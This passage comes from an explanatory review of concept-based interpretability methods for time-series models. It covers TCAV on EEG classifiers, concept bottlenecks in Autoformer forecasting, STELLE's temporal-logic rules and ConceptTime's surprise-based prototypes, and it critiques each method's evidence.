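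They used 75 examples per concept, a third of them to check the CAV, and repeated the procedure with 100 random samples. Three kinds of epileptic activity had significant scores in all four layers tested, while eye movements and background activity mostly did not. The score for spikes remained high when the examples came from 45 patients at another hospital. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one hospital's equipment or labelling.

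Among the frequency bands, only the slow delta and theta waves had significant scores, with both filtered and simulated examples. The simulated results suggest that the frequency itself mattered. Simulated waves look nothing like a real EEG, so a CAV might just separate artificial signals from real ones, but the other three bands were equally artificial and had no significant effect. The results were less stable when Brenner and colleagues compared the bands with each other. Delta lost its effect, while alpha, beta and gamma had high scores in some layers.

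The results for age show that statistically significant TCAV scores can be misleading. Recordings from elderly patients had significant scores in some layers, although the classifier that produced the CAV could hardly tell them from random recordings. Brenner and colleagues recommend first testing whether a layer contains the concept. They also found that the CAV classifiers were less accurate in the last layers, where the TCAV scores were less consistent.

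These TCAV scores show more than the co-occurrence of a concept and a diagnosis, but neither team removed theta waves or discharges from a recording to see whether the diagnosis changed. Such tests are fairly easy to run on signals. Holzapfel and colleagues mention an earlier method that creates contrast examples by filtering certain frequencies out of a series. The original and filtered series come from the same patient and sensor, which removes many of the other differences that a CAV could represent.

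### A bottleneck for forecasts

TCAV leaves the network as it is, whereas van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, built concepts into Autoformer, a network that forecasts quantities such as electricity use. They divided one layer into three parts. During training, they pushed the first part to resemble the forecast of a simple linear model and the second to resemble the hour of the day. They left the third part free to learn anything else.

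To measure resemblance, they used a score from 0 to 1 that is high when inputs that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other. Training minimised

$$0.7 \times \text{forecast error} + 0.3 \times (1 - \text{average resemblance})$$

They tried this with two parts of the layer, its attention heads and its feed-forward block. On the electricity data, resemblance to the hour of the day was 0.99 in the attention heads and 0.77 in the feed-forward block. Resemblance to the linear model was only about 0.6 in both, so it would be partly wrong to treat the linear-model part as the linear model itself. The free part also lets through information that neither concept describes.

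The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better.

| Data | Linear model | Autoformer, no bottleneck | Attention bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity use | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.231 | 0.207 |
| Traffic | 0.420 | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.393 |
| Weather | 0.006 | 0.269 | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Illness | 1.027 | 3.405 | 3.586 | 3.661 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
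| Power transformers | 0.034 | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.174 |

The bottleneck usually made the forecasts slightly worse. More importantly, the linear model that served as a concept had the lowest error on four of the six datasets. It is also easy to interpret, so on those datasets the more complicated network has little to offer. Still, the gap for the weather data is so large that the linear model may have had an easier forecasting task. (The feed-forward result for traffic also looks odd, because by mean absolute error that model was only 0.01 better than the one without a bottleneck.)

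van Sprang and colleagues also changed a concept and observed the effect, which the EEG studies didn't do. They gave the network timestamps that were wrong by up to 23 hours, then replaced the activations in the hour-of-day part with those for the correct time. With the feed-forward bottleneck, the forecasts improved for every shift and became almost as good as with correct timestamps. With the attention bottleneck, the correction made forecasts worse for small shifts, even though that part resembled the hour of the day more closely.

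This is good evidence that the hour-of-day part of the feed-forward bottleneck affects the forecast as intended. It also shows that resemblance to a concept doesn't guarantee that a correction will work. The correction has little practical use here, because someone who knows the right time could correct the timestamps instead.

### Concepts written as rules

Signal temporal logic, a formal language that engineers use to describe how systems should behave, offers a way to write many more concepts. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, give the example of a room that reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stays above 22 degrees for an hour:

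$$F_{[0,10]}\left(x \ge 25 \ \wedge\ G_{[0,60]}\, x \ge 22\right)$$

$F$ means "at some point in this period" and $G$ means "throughout this period". A computer can check such a rule on any recording, and also calculate how clearly the recording satisfies or breaks it. For a simple limit $c$, this margin is

$$\text{always above } c:\ \min_t (x_t - c), \qquad \text{at some point above } c:\ \max_t (x_t - c)$$

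If the temperature ranges from 21.5 to 26 degrees and the limit is 22, the first rule fails by 0.5 degrees and the second holds by 4.

The method, STELLE, generates short rules at random, so nobody has to write them by hand. It calculates each rule's margins on a fixed set of signals and keeps the rule only if they differ enough from the margins of the rules already chosen. It also prefers simpler rules. A classifier then learns which rules matter for each class. Ferfoglia and colleagues report that STELLE's accuracy is competitive with that of other methods.

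This approach suits small datasets in one respect, because the rules need no labelled examples and mean the same thing in every recording. But when there are few recordings, some of the many rules will separate the classes by chance, as with AnyBottle's candidate features. STELLE also adjusts the time periods in its rules to the length of the recordings, so "within ten minutes" may become "within ten seconds" in a shorter recording, which could completely change the rule's medical meaning.

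STELLE's scores are also less direct than its rules, because they measure how well the recording and the rule match across many other signals rather than the rule's margin on the recording itself. A reader should therefore check whether the recording satisfies the rule in the explanation.

### Concepts based on surprise

Rules describe what a signal does, but the same behaviour can mean different things in different contexts. A flat stretch is normal after a quiet period and surprising after a spike. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, use this idea in a method called ConceptTime. They first train a network on unlabelled series to forecast each value from the earlier ones. The forecast consists of an expected value $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the surprise for a single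 channel is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log \sigma_t^2 + \frac{(x_t - \mu_t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

ConceptTime divides a time series at moments of high surprise into pieces of 8 to 40 steps. Surprise depends on both the network's error and the standard deviation it predicted. For example, an error of 3 gives a surprise of 4.5 if the predicted standard deviation was 1, but only about 1.6 if it was 3. ConceptTime summarises each piece by the network's predictions, the shape of its errors and when the surprise occurred. Clustering these summaries gives 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the centre of each cluster serves as a prototype. A small classifier then predicts the label from each piece's similarity to the prototypes.

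This avoids having to decide in advance how long a pattern should be, but it may make the concepts harder to recognise. Two pieces that look quite different can belong to the same concept because they departed from the network's predictions in similar ways. A reader who sees the training pieces closest to a prototype may find nothing they have in common.

Abeywickrama and colleagues found that a classifier of wearable-sensor data was 87.7% accurate with summaries of the network's expectations but only 42.7% accurate with measures of the raw signal's shape. However, the summaries include the average expected value of each channel, which is likely to be close to the signal's own average, while the shape measures leave out the average. If the average level alone helps to tell lying down from standing, much of the gap may have nothing to do with surprise. A comparison with the raw signal's own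 average and variance would show how much the forecasts add.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also say that their concepts are immune to leakage because the network learns them without labels. This does prevent training from adding label information to the concepts. But the clusters have no meaning until someone names them, and the scores of a cluster named "sudden calm" may still contain much more information about the label than that name suggests.

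The distance to the nearest prototype can also be used to detect recordings unlike anything the model has learned. If a piece is far from every prototype, the model can decline to classify it. In the best case, this distance separated unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, while the classifier's own confidence was little better than guessing.

ConceptTime also did well with few labels. On an EEG dataset for detecting seizures, it was almost 98% accurate with 1% of the labels, compared with 95.1% for InceptionTime and 94.7% for MiniRocket, which trains a linear classifier on the outputs of fixed filters. But Abeywickrama and colleagues learned the forecasts and concepts from all the training recordings, including the 99% without labels. They also used a validation set to choose the number of pieces and the kinds of summary, which requires further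 labels. The result is promising for a hospital with thousands of unlabelled recordings. One with only a few dozen recordings would have to train the forecasting network on those, or find similar recordings elsewhere, as ProtoSSL does for ECGs.
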